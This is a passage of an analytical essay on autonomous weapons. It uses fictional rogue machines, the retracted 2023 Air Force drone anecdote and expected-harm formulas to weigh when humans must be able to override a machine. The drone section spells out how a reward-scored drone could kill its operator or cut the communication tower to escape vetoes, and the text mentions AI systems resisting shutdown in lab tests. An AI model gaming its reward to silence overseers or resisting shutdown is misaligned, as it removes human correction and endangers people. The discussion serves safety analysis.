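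M-5's inventor tries to reason with it first, but ends up lamenting his own career. Kirk then gets M-5 to state that its purpose is to protect life, and asks it to scan the ship it has just attacked for survivors. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, M-5 finds none, accepts that it has committed murder and shuts itself down. Kirk's argument relies on a fact that M-5 can check with its own sensors and a value that it already holds, so it would have had no effect on a machine that didn't object to murder. The inventor had copied his own mind into M-5, and TrekCore's *Episode Quotes* includes M-5's statement that "murder is contrary to the laws of man and God".

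In "Dreadnought", a 1996 episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, the engineer B'Elanna Torres meets a missile that she once captured from an enemy, the Cardassians, and reprogrammed to attack them. The missile has since been swept across the galaxy and, as TrekToday's *Retro Review* explains, has mistaken a peaceful planet for the Cardassian base it was meant to hit. Torres goes aboard and explains the mistake. Green (2004) recounts in *Dreadnought* that the missile appears to shut down, then resumes its course after she leaves.

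Torres had built the missile's defences against this kind of interference, so it takes her request as a sign that she is working for the Cardassians. It also can't check her story. According to Reactor, the missile won't believe where it is because its navigation systems are damaged. Torres returns, starts an old Cardassian program that competes with the missile's own for control, and finally cuts through its power core. Meanwhile, Captain Janeway has evacuated almost everyone from *Voyager* and prepared to blow the ship up in the missile's path.

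In the 1999 *Voyager* episode "Warhead", an intelligent bomb threatens to detonate unless the crew take it to its target. Its makers have ended their war and sent out a recall, but the bomb never received it. The crew learn about the recall while reconstructing the bomb's damaged memory, but the bomb dismisses it as an enemy forgery. Harry Kim, a junior officer, eventually convinces the bomb by pointing out that the recall carries a code that is almost impossible to break. More than 30 similar bombs have also missed the recall and won't listen, so the persuaded bomb rejoins them and blows itself up, destroying them all.

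Kim's argument also explains why the president fails in *Fail-Safe*. Both are telling the truth, but only Kim has evidence that a liar would find hard to produce. Suppose the bomb starts out 99% sure that any recall will be a forgery, and an enemy has only one chance in 10,000 of forging the code. After verifying the code, the bomb should be about 99% sure that the recall is genuine. But if half of all forgeries would pass the test, as they might if the test were recognising a voice, the bomb should still be 98% sure that the recall is forged.

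John Carpenter's comedy *Dark Star* (1974) shows how an argument can be too general. A talking bomb twice deploys by mistake, first because of a malfunction and then because an escaped alien triggers it, and each time the ship's computer talks it back into the bomb bay. The third time, the computer is damaged and the bomb is stuck to the ship while it counts down. An officer, Doolittle, goes outside in a spacesuit and argues that the bomb can't be certain it received a genuine order, because it can't be certain of anything outside itself. The bomb stops the countdown to think, concludes that it can be sure only of its own existence and its purpose, which is to explode, and does so. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Dark Star* describes these conversations as debates about phenomenology, the study of experience. Doolittle's argument makes the bomb doubt the order, but also the ship, the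 crew and everything else it might have had reason to spare.

### Choosing between force and argument

Before choosing force, the characters have to consider who will die if it works or goes wrong. Destroying the *Enterprise* would kill the 20 or so people left aboard for the trial. Janeway might lose her ship and her life if she destroys Dreadnought. An attack may also set off a bomb, as in "Warhead".

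Persuasion saves those lives if it works, but it requires a machine that can revise its beliefs, a way to communicate with it, enough time to persuade it, and a reason to trust its answer.

| Story | Evidence the machine would accept | How people reached it | Time | Reason to trust its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Ultimate Computer" | Its own scan for survivors | Speaking to it on board | Enough, though hundreds had already died | It shut down and left the ship defenceless |
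| "Dreadnought" | None, since its navigation was damaged | Going aboard | Ran out | None, and its first answer was a lie |
| "Warhead" | A recall code that was very hard to forge | Through a hologram it had taken over | Enough | It gave up its hostages and went to destroy the other bombs |
| *Dark Star* | None, once it doubted everything | Speaking to it from a spacesuit | A short pause | None |

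The last requirement is easy to overlook because the story often seems finished when the machine agrees. "Dreadnought" shows that a machine's agreement is weak evidence that it will comply. Torres would have done better to disable the missile's engine, or at least to stay until *Voyager* confirmed that the missile had stopped.

Kirk has to persuade Wesley as well as M-5. After M-5 shuts down, the *Enterprise* still can't communicate, and the other ships are closing in to destroy it. Kirk leaves the shields down and hopes Wesley will understand. The official synopsis on TrekCore calls this a gamble that the fleet won't fire on an undefended ship.

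Judged by expected deaths, waiting is a bad bet. Wesley has three ships left. If each carries about 400 people, waiting risks about 1,200 lives, while firing would kill about 20. More generally, if force would kill *D* people and a failed attempt at persuasion would kill *H*, relying on persuasion alone leads to fewer deaths on average only if its chance of failure is below *D*/*H*. For Wesley that is 20/1,200, so he would have to be more than 98% sure that the attacks were over. But the lowered shields also make waiting less dangerous, because his ships can destroy the *Enterprise* quickly if it starts to move.

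Janeway avoids the dilemma by preparing to use force while Torres is still trying to stop the missile. This is usually the better plan, as long as the preparations don't provoke the weapon. But the time for talking runs out before the weapon arrives. If a missile is ten minutes from a city and an interceptor needs four minutes to reach it at a safe distance, there are six minutes to talk. If checking that the missile has really stopped takes two minutes, only four are left for talking.

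Delay therefore strengthens the case for force, even if persuasion is going well. M-5 also kills people while the crew look for a way to stop it, and a lie like Dreadnought's wastes minutes and makes the next promise harder to believe. But acting quickly can also be a mistake. Wesley is about to kill Kirk for attacks Kirk didn't order, because the fleet has identified the right ship but misunderstood who is controlling it. Only the delay prevents a second disaster.

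### The drone that killed its operator

In 2023 many people mistook a story of this kind for a real experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a drone sent to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. According to PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, Hamilton said training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was preferred, so when the operator refused a strike, it attacked the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

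The Society originally reported, in an account preserved by Willison (2023), that this happened in "one simulated test". The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* helped spread the story. On 2 June the Society added a correction in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and called the story a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The story is therefore not evidence that any drone has behaved this way, even in a simulator.

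It does describe a real problem with scoring a machine only on what it destroys. Suppose a drone gets 10 points for each missile site. It finds ten sites and the operator vetoes three of the attacks, so obeying earns 70 points. If it can kill the operator and attack all ten, it earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces that to 50, which is worse than obeying. But destroying the tower carries no penalty and still earns 100.

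Destroying the tower helps the drone only if it can attack without approval. Hamilton's drone supposedly left the final decision to a human, yet it gained by silencing that human, so its designers must have let it attack unless the human objected. They would also have had to make the operator and the tower possible targets in the simulation, and the drone would have had to try attacking them during training to learn that doing so raised its score.

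Changing the scoring could also help. If the drone also gets 10 points for obeying a veto, it earns 100 either way and gains nothing by cutting the link. But the reward has to be about right. At 15 points per veto obeyed, the drone would do best by proposing targets the operator was sure to refuse.

### Where the stories mislead

The weapons in the real accidents didn't refuse orders, and they couldn't discuss them. The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 fired because it carried out an order that the tactical director had misunderstood. An operator who sees a loitering munition diving at a milk tanker can't reason with it and can only use an abort function, if there is one. Engineers can correct the software later. Some current AI systems have interfered with shutdown commands in laboratory tests, so the idea of a machine that resists being switched off has some basis in fact,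 but it doesn't explain any of those accidents.

Fictional characters also tend to know that the target is wrong. Torres knows the planet is peaceful and Kirk knows the exercise isn't a battle, so their problem is how to stop the machine. The crew of the *Vincennes* and, it seems, the people behind the Minab strike believed they had the right target. An off switch would have helped only if somebody had first noticed the mistake.

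*Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* are more realistic here, although they are older and have no talking machines. Their disasters come from a faulty signal, jamming, a damaged radio, and crews who follow their procedures. In the real cases, too, the ones who needed persuading were people. The captain of the *Sides* never tried to persuade the crew of the *Vincennes*, and the crew of the *Gettysburg* did not promptly cease fire after a radioed plea.

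## When must a human be able to override the machine?

People want a human override for different reasons. They hope a person will catch the machine's mistakes, they want somebody to answer for the deaths, and many think it wrong for a machine to choose who dies, however well it chooses. The first reason justifies a veto only where people improve the result. The second requires someone who decided on the attack and could foresee its effects, which may not require an override. The third, which concerns dignity, requires a human judgement about each person killed, even if that judgement makes the result worse.

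### When a veto pays

Suppose an operator checks every target before the software attacks it. If the target is wrong and she notices, the veto prevents a wrong strike. If she rejects a valid target, the threat survives. The check also takes time, whatever she decides. The veto therefore reduces the expected harm if

*p* · *c* · *h* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *m* + *d*

where

- *p* is the chance that the target is wrong,
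- *c* is the chance that she catches a wrong target,
- *h* is the harm of a wrong strike,
- *f* is the chance that she vetoes a valid target,
- *m* is the cost of a missed threat, and
- *d* is the cost of the delay.

Suppose that 5% of the targets a munition selects over a road are wrong, and that the operator catches 30% of these but also rejects 5% of the valid ones. If a wrong strike counts as 100 units of harm, a missed launcher as 10 and the delay as 0.5, the veto prevents an average of 1.5 units of harm per target and causes about 0.98, so it is worth having. For a ship under attack, a missed missile might count as 1,000 units. With the other figures unchanged, the veto would then cause 48 units of harm per target, far more than it prevents.

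With the munition's figures, the veto breaks even if the operator catches about 20% of the wrong targets. Experiments on how often people catch a machine's errors have found rates both above and below that. Better software weakens the case for a veto. If only 1% of the targets are wrong, the left side falls to 0.3 while the right side stays at about 1. If overrides are judged purely by their results, the army would then do better to let the software attack unchecked.

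Whether a veto helps also depends on its kind. An operator may have to approve each attack, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate, or may only have the chance to object, which they compare to a switch. With a gate, an operator who is distracted or unsure rejects valid targets by doing nothing, which raises *f*. With a switch, she stops only the attacks she acts against, which lowers *f* but probably also lowers *c*. If she still caught 30% of the errors, a switch would do more good than harm on the ship as long as she wrongly stopped fewer than about one valid interception in 1,000. A cease-fire button can therefore be worth having on a ship even if requiring approval for each shot is not.

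She can also check only the targets that the software marks as doubtful. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the software marks 100 as doubtful, including 25 of the wrong ones. Checking all 1,000 reduces harm by a net 525 units. Checking only the doubtful 100 reduces it by about 660, because it causes much less delay and fewer mistaken vetoes. But it catches only half as many wrong targets, and it works only if the software can identify which targets are likely to be wrong.

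The formula has several limitations. A commander whose soldiers are under fire will set *m* higher than a villager would, and no measurement can settle which of them is right. The formula also treats each attack separately, so it leaves out the drivers who could be saved wherever the fleet operates when a veto reveals that the software attacks milk tankers. It assumes that adding a check changes nothing else, but a commander who knows that someone checks each target may accept worse software or order more attacks. Finally, it counts a death the same whoever chose it, which conflicts with the arguments from responsibility and dignity.

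### Someone who decided and could foresee

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) argues that soldiers fight justly only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths they cause, including the deaths of enemy soldiers. Otherwise, Sparrow writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin". He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or made a targeting error. If a human had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

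Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame and rejects each. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and the more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control what it does. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Armies already hold commanders responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence the choice without determining it. The machine can't take the blame because punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that could move us to sympathy. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk.

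*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies that arguments of this kind rest on an incoherent idea and that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle. There is a tension in Sparrow's argument, because the machine has to be independent enough to relieve the commander of blame but not enough to bear any itself. He responds that child soldiers are in this position. They make their own decisions, so their commanders don't fully control them, but they are too young to be blamed for what they do.

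The law on child soldiers could also be a model for closing the gap in responsibility. Under the Rome Statute it is a war crime to use children under 15 in hostilities, so a court can punish an adult for sending a child to fight even if it can't fully blame anyone for a particular killing. States could likewise make it a crime to launch an unpredictable weapon. Victims' families would then have someone to blame, even if no one chose that particular death.

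Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but think that a person of high enough standing could accept that responsibility voluntarily. They call this a "blank check". It largely answers the worry that blaming the commander would be unfair, because a volunteer can't easily complain. But it separates blame from control. If a general accepts responsibility for every attack in advance and then influences none of them, punishing him corrects nothing, unless the prospect of punishment makes him insist on better tests beforehand.

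Sparrow's argument mostly concerns future weapons. He accepts that existing ones still resemble other long-range weapons that can go astray. A munition that mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher makes the kind of targeting error that he excludes from his example, so the commander who accepted that risk can be held responsible for it.

The commander still has to know what risk he is accepting. A gunner can't tell which shell will land wide, but he knows roughly how many will and how far. A commander can know the risk in the same way if testers have measured how often the munition picks the wrong vehicle on roads like the one where he plans to use it. Without such tests, he is guessing. To hold him responsible, then, militaries must test the weapon realistically and limit its use to the conditions the tests cover. A human needs a veto only where the commander couldn't otherwise foresee what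 the weapon would attack.

A human veto may not ensure that a person is responsible for a weapon's errors. Sparrow expects human approval to work for a while, until faster combat and vulnerable radio links push armies to drop it. Once one army does, its rivals will have a strong incentive to follow. He also describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to label other aircraft as friendly or hostile. If a label is wrong, the pilot decides to fire based on information he could not check.

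### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to specify what kind of control would leave somebody responsible. They start from a theory of free will according to which people control their actions if the process that produces an action responds to reasons and is genuinely their own. Someone acting from a phobia lacks control because the phobia doesn't respond to reasons, and someone who has been brainwashed lacks it because the process isn't their own. They extend this theory to weapons by setting two conditions that a system must meet.

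Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one condition tracking. The weapon, together with the people and equipment around it, has to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Good results in familiar conditions don't prove that it does, because it must also respond correctly if the facts are different. For example, it should report children at the target if, and only if, they are there. Their example of a failure is a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves, much as Shaya's network could name vehicles from the ground around them.

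The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the military will handle them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control in this case, even though everyone means well. If the anonymous officials are right about Minab, something similar happened there, because staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence and its maker said it was not responsible for that.

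Having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee either condition. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on enables each attack without understanding any of them. The conditions also don't require anyone to make a decision shortly before impact. A commander who understands a munition and sends it only where it will behave as he intends can control it from a distance and hours in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can change the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving driverless cars lanes without pedestrians. For a munition, the equivalent is an area without civilians.

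In 2018 they doubted that any existing weapon could meet the tracking condition in unstructured surroundings such as modern battlefields. They also think following NATO's targeting procedures isn't enough, because a commander can complete every step without understanding the weapon.

Both conditions concern control, not whether the attack is right. On this account, a commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a town satisfies them, because the weapon does what he wants and he can be held responsible for it. Requiring both conditions would therefore not protect the town, although it would help a court convict him.

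### A judgement about each person

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that nobody may take a human life without "an informed and considered human decision" in each use of force, even if machines decide well. He compares killing in war to a trial. Due process gives people the right to question a rule and how a court applies it, and to appeal to human reason, so he would reject an automated judge no matter how accurate it was.

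In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, formerly the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, separates two questions, "Can they do it?" and "Should they do it?" He accepts that machines may one day pick targets better than people and save many lives, but he would still forbid using fully autonomous weapons against people, because that would violate their rights to life and dignity. He has no special objection to weapons under meaningful human control.

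Even when humans control the weapons, they rarely make a separate judgement about each person they kill. Heyns himself notes that the laws of war let commanders target categories of people without identifying individuals. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't consider each man in it, so a strict rule that someone must judge every person killed would also condemn most artillery.

Philosophers have argued over this comparison. In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow objects that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers. A reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect (2016)*, calls the supposed difference from accepted weapons illusory. Amanda Sharkey (2018), who also criticizes autonomous weapons, agrees that other weapons compromise dignity and that the concept of dignity is ambiguous. She advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

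A more defensible version of the argument would require a human judgement about each attack. The artillery crew's commander has decided to shell that trench at that moment, whereas nobody has considered the soldier found by a munition that searches for its own targets. This version loses some of the argument's original force, because the men in the trench still die without anyone having thought about them individually. But it doesn't imply that all artillery is wrong, and it identifies something new about autonomous weapons.

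Many people seem to share the intuition. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The survey doesn't show that the intuition is correct. The paper also cites earlier work in which some opponents' views depended on how well the weapons worked, so those opponents might change their minds if the machines made fewer errors.

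Respecting human dignity requires a demanding form of approval. Asaro says the person must have enough time, training and information, and must be accountable for the decision. Without these, the person "may be no better than an automaton", so 20 seconds per name would probably not be enough. The power to abort an attack isn't enough either, because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Limits set in advance also fall short because, as Baum and Laux explain, they determine which decisions a system may make but can't correct any particular one. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* likewise finds that arguments based on moral duty support especially restrictive readings of meaningful human control. But Asaro's principle concerns human lives, so it doesn't require anyone to approve the destruction of a missile.

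### If machines behaved better than soldiers

Heyns and Asaro both summarise the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that machines might obey the laws of war better than people do. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot first, whereas a robot could move closer to see and fire only if fired upon. Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that would contain the laws of war as fixed constraints and block any attack that broke them. Heyns takes the argument seriously because he considers human compliance with these laws "appallingly low".

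A robot can hold its fire until it is shot at because nobody is inside it. That is equally true of a robot that a person operates remotely, so Arkin's example is a better argument for removing soldiers from danger than for removing them from the decision to fire. Autonomy itself adds less, though it may still matter because a remote operator can be angry or exhausted, and a robot without an operator doesn't need a radio link.

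The governor also depends on the software that identifies the target. If that software labels a milk tanker as a launcher, the governor checks whether attacking a launcher is permitted and lets the attack proceed. Asaro adds that the laws of war are hard to write as constraints. To decide whether a civilian has lost protection by joining the fighting, an attacker has to judge whether the civilian's act is likely to cause enough harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to support one side against another. A man carrying a rifle past a checkpoint, for example, may be a fighter, a policeman or a hunter.

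*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that supporters who call autonomous weapons more humane are idealising them. It holds that these weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets, partly by making killing routine. If so, comparing one soldier with one robot would miss part of the harm, because an army that finds killing easy may order more of it.

Heyns thinks demanding perfect compliance from machines would be too strict, since soldiers also make mistakes. But he wants machines to meet a higher standard than the average soldier, much as the law expects more of a medical specialist than of a general practitioner. One of his reasons is that the people who judge soldiers are usually soldiers themselves and may be too lenient.

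Armies could have part of what Arkin wants, without giving machines the decision to kill, by letting the governor software block a person's attack but not start one. An attack would then need both a soldier's decision and the software's clearance, which could stop a soldier acting in anger. This fits Asaro's proposal to spend research money on improving human decisions. But the software, like the soldier, could block an attack by mistake, so this arrangement suits a patrol in a city much better than a ship with a missile approaching.

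### Five rules and four cases

There are five candidate rules: require human approval of every attack; require that a human can abort an attack at any time; require limits set in advance; ban autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC (2026) recommends; or add nothing to existing law. The rules lead to the same result in many situations, but they differ in these four.

| Rule | Ship under missile attack | Radar-hunting munition | Drone that has lost its link near a village | Anti-personnel system in a city |
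|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every attack | Crew may be too slow | Only if a person can inspect and approve the radar | May attack only a target that someone approved earlier | Only if a person approves each attack |
| Standing power to abort | Allowed if a cease-fire counts | Only with a working link | Must break off | Allowed while an operator can intervene |
| Limits set in advance | Allowed | Allowed if the crew can vouch for every radar in the area | May continue within its limits | Hard to satisfy among civilians |
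| Ban on targeting people | Allowed | Allowed, though the radar's crew may die | Depends on whether it hunts vehicles or people | Forbidden |
| No new rule | Allowed if the crew take feasible precautions | Allowed if lawful in that area | Allowed if the attack is still lawful | Allowed only if it can distinguish fighters from civilians |

On the ship, only the approval rule causes serious problems. Nobody is aboard the missile, so dignity gives no reason for a person to approve its destruction, and the great harm a missed missile could do counts against waiting. But the object may not be a missile. In a strait full of airliners, *p* is higher than in an empty sea and a wrong strike may kill hundreds, so the same ship may need a person's approval to fire in the strait but not in the empty sea. Approval does not always prevent a wrong strike, since a person gave the order aboard the *Vincennes*.

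For the radar-hunting munition, the disagreement is about whether a person can judge an attack hours before it happens. Someone who cares mainly about responsibility can accept limits on the weapon instead of a communications link to it, provided that the crew know which radars are in the area, as they may well do at sea, far from any airport. Heyns argues that people who send a weapon somewhere without civilians have already made the legal distinction between civilian and military targets by choosing the place. Someone who wants every error to remain correctable will still insist on a link.

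The ban on targeting people is narrower than the argument from dignity. The same munition, for example, can kill a radar's crew without anyone having considered those particular people. Such an attack is wrong if dignity requires a judgement about everyone who dies, but acceptable if dignity forbids only machines that select people as targets. The ICRC's proposed ban follows the narrower reading.

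Suppose the operator of the drone near the village approved an attack on a launcher and the link failed a minute later. The approval rule would allow the attack because a human approved it. The abort rule would not, because the operator can no longer call it off if a school bus arrives. The rules differ on whether a human decision has to stay up to date. A supporter of the approval rule could reasonably say that it does, since an out-of-date decision is hardly an informed one.

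The veto formula gives a rough answer here. Breaking off whenever the link fails is like a veto that stops every attack, right or wrong, so *c* and *f* are both 1. Ignoring the effects of delay, breaking off is better if *p* is greater than *m* / (*h* + *m*). If a wrong strike is weighted at 100 and a missed launcher at 10, the drone should break off when the chance that the attack is now wrong exceeds about 9%. The chance may be lower than that seconds after an approval in an empty valley, but it could easily be higher several minutes after an approval near a village.

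The disagreement is deepest in the city. Suppose that soldiers on patrol wrongly kill ten civilians in a month and that autonomous machines doing the same work would wrongly kill five. Someone who judges only by results would send the machines, and existing law might allow it. Heyns would still refuse, and so has to accept five more civilian deaths for the sake of the principle. A supporter of Arkin can ask how dying by a human's mistake serves the dignity of those five people. Heyns can answer that everyone the machines targeted, including the fighters, would have died without a human judging that they should. More data can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides already agree about the numbers.

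The choice is hypothetical so far, because nobody has published a test in which a machine distinguished fighters from civilians in a real city better than soldiers did. Until someone does, people who care only about results also have good reason to keep such machines out of cities.
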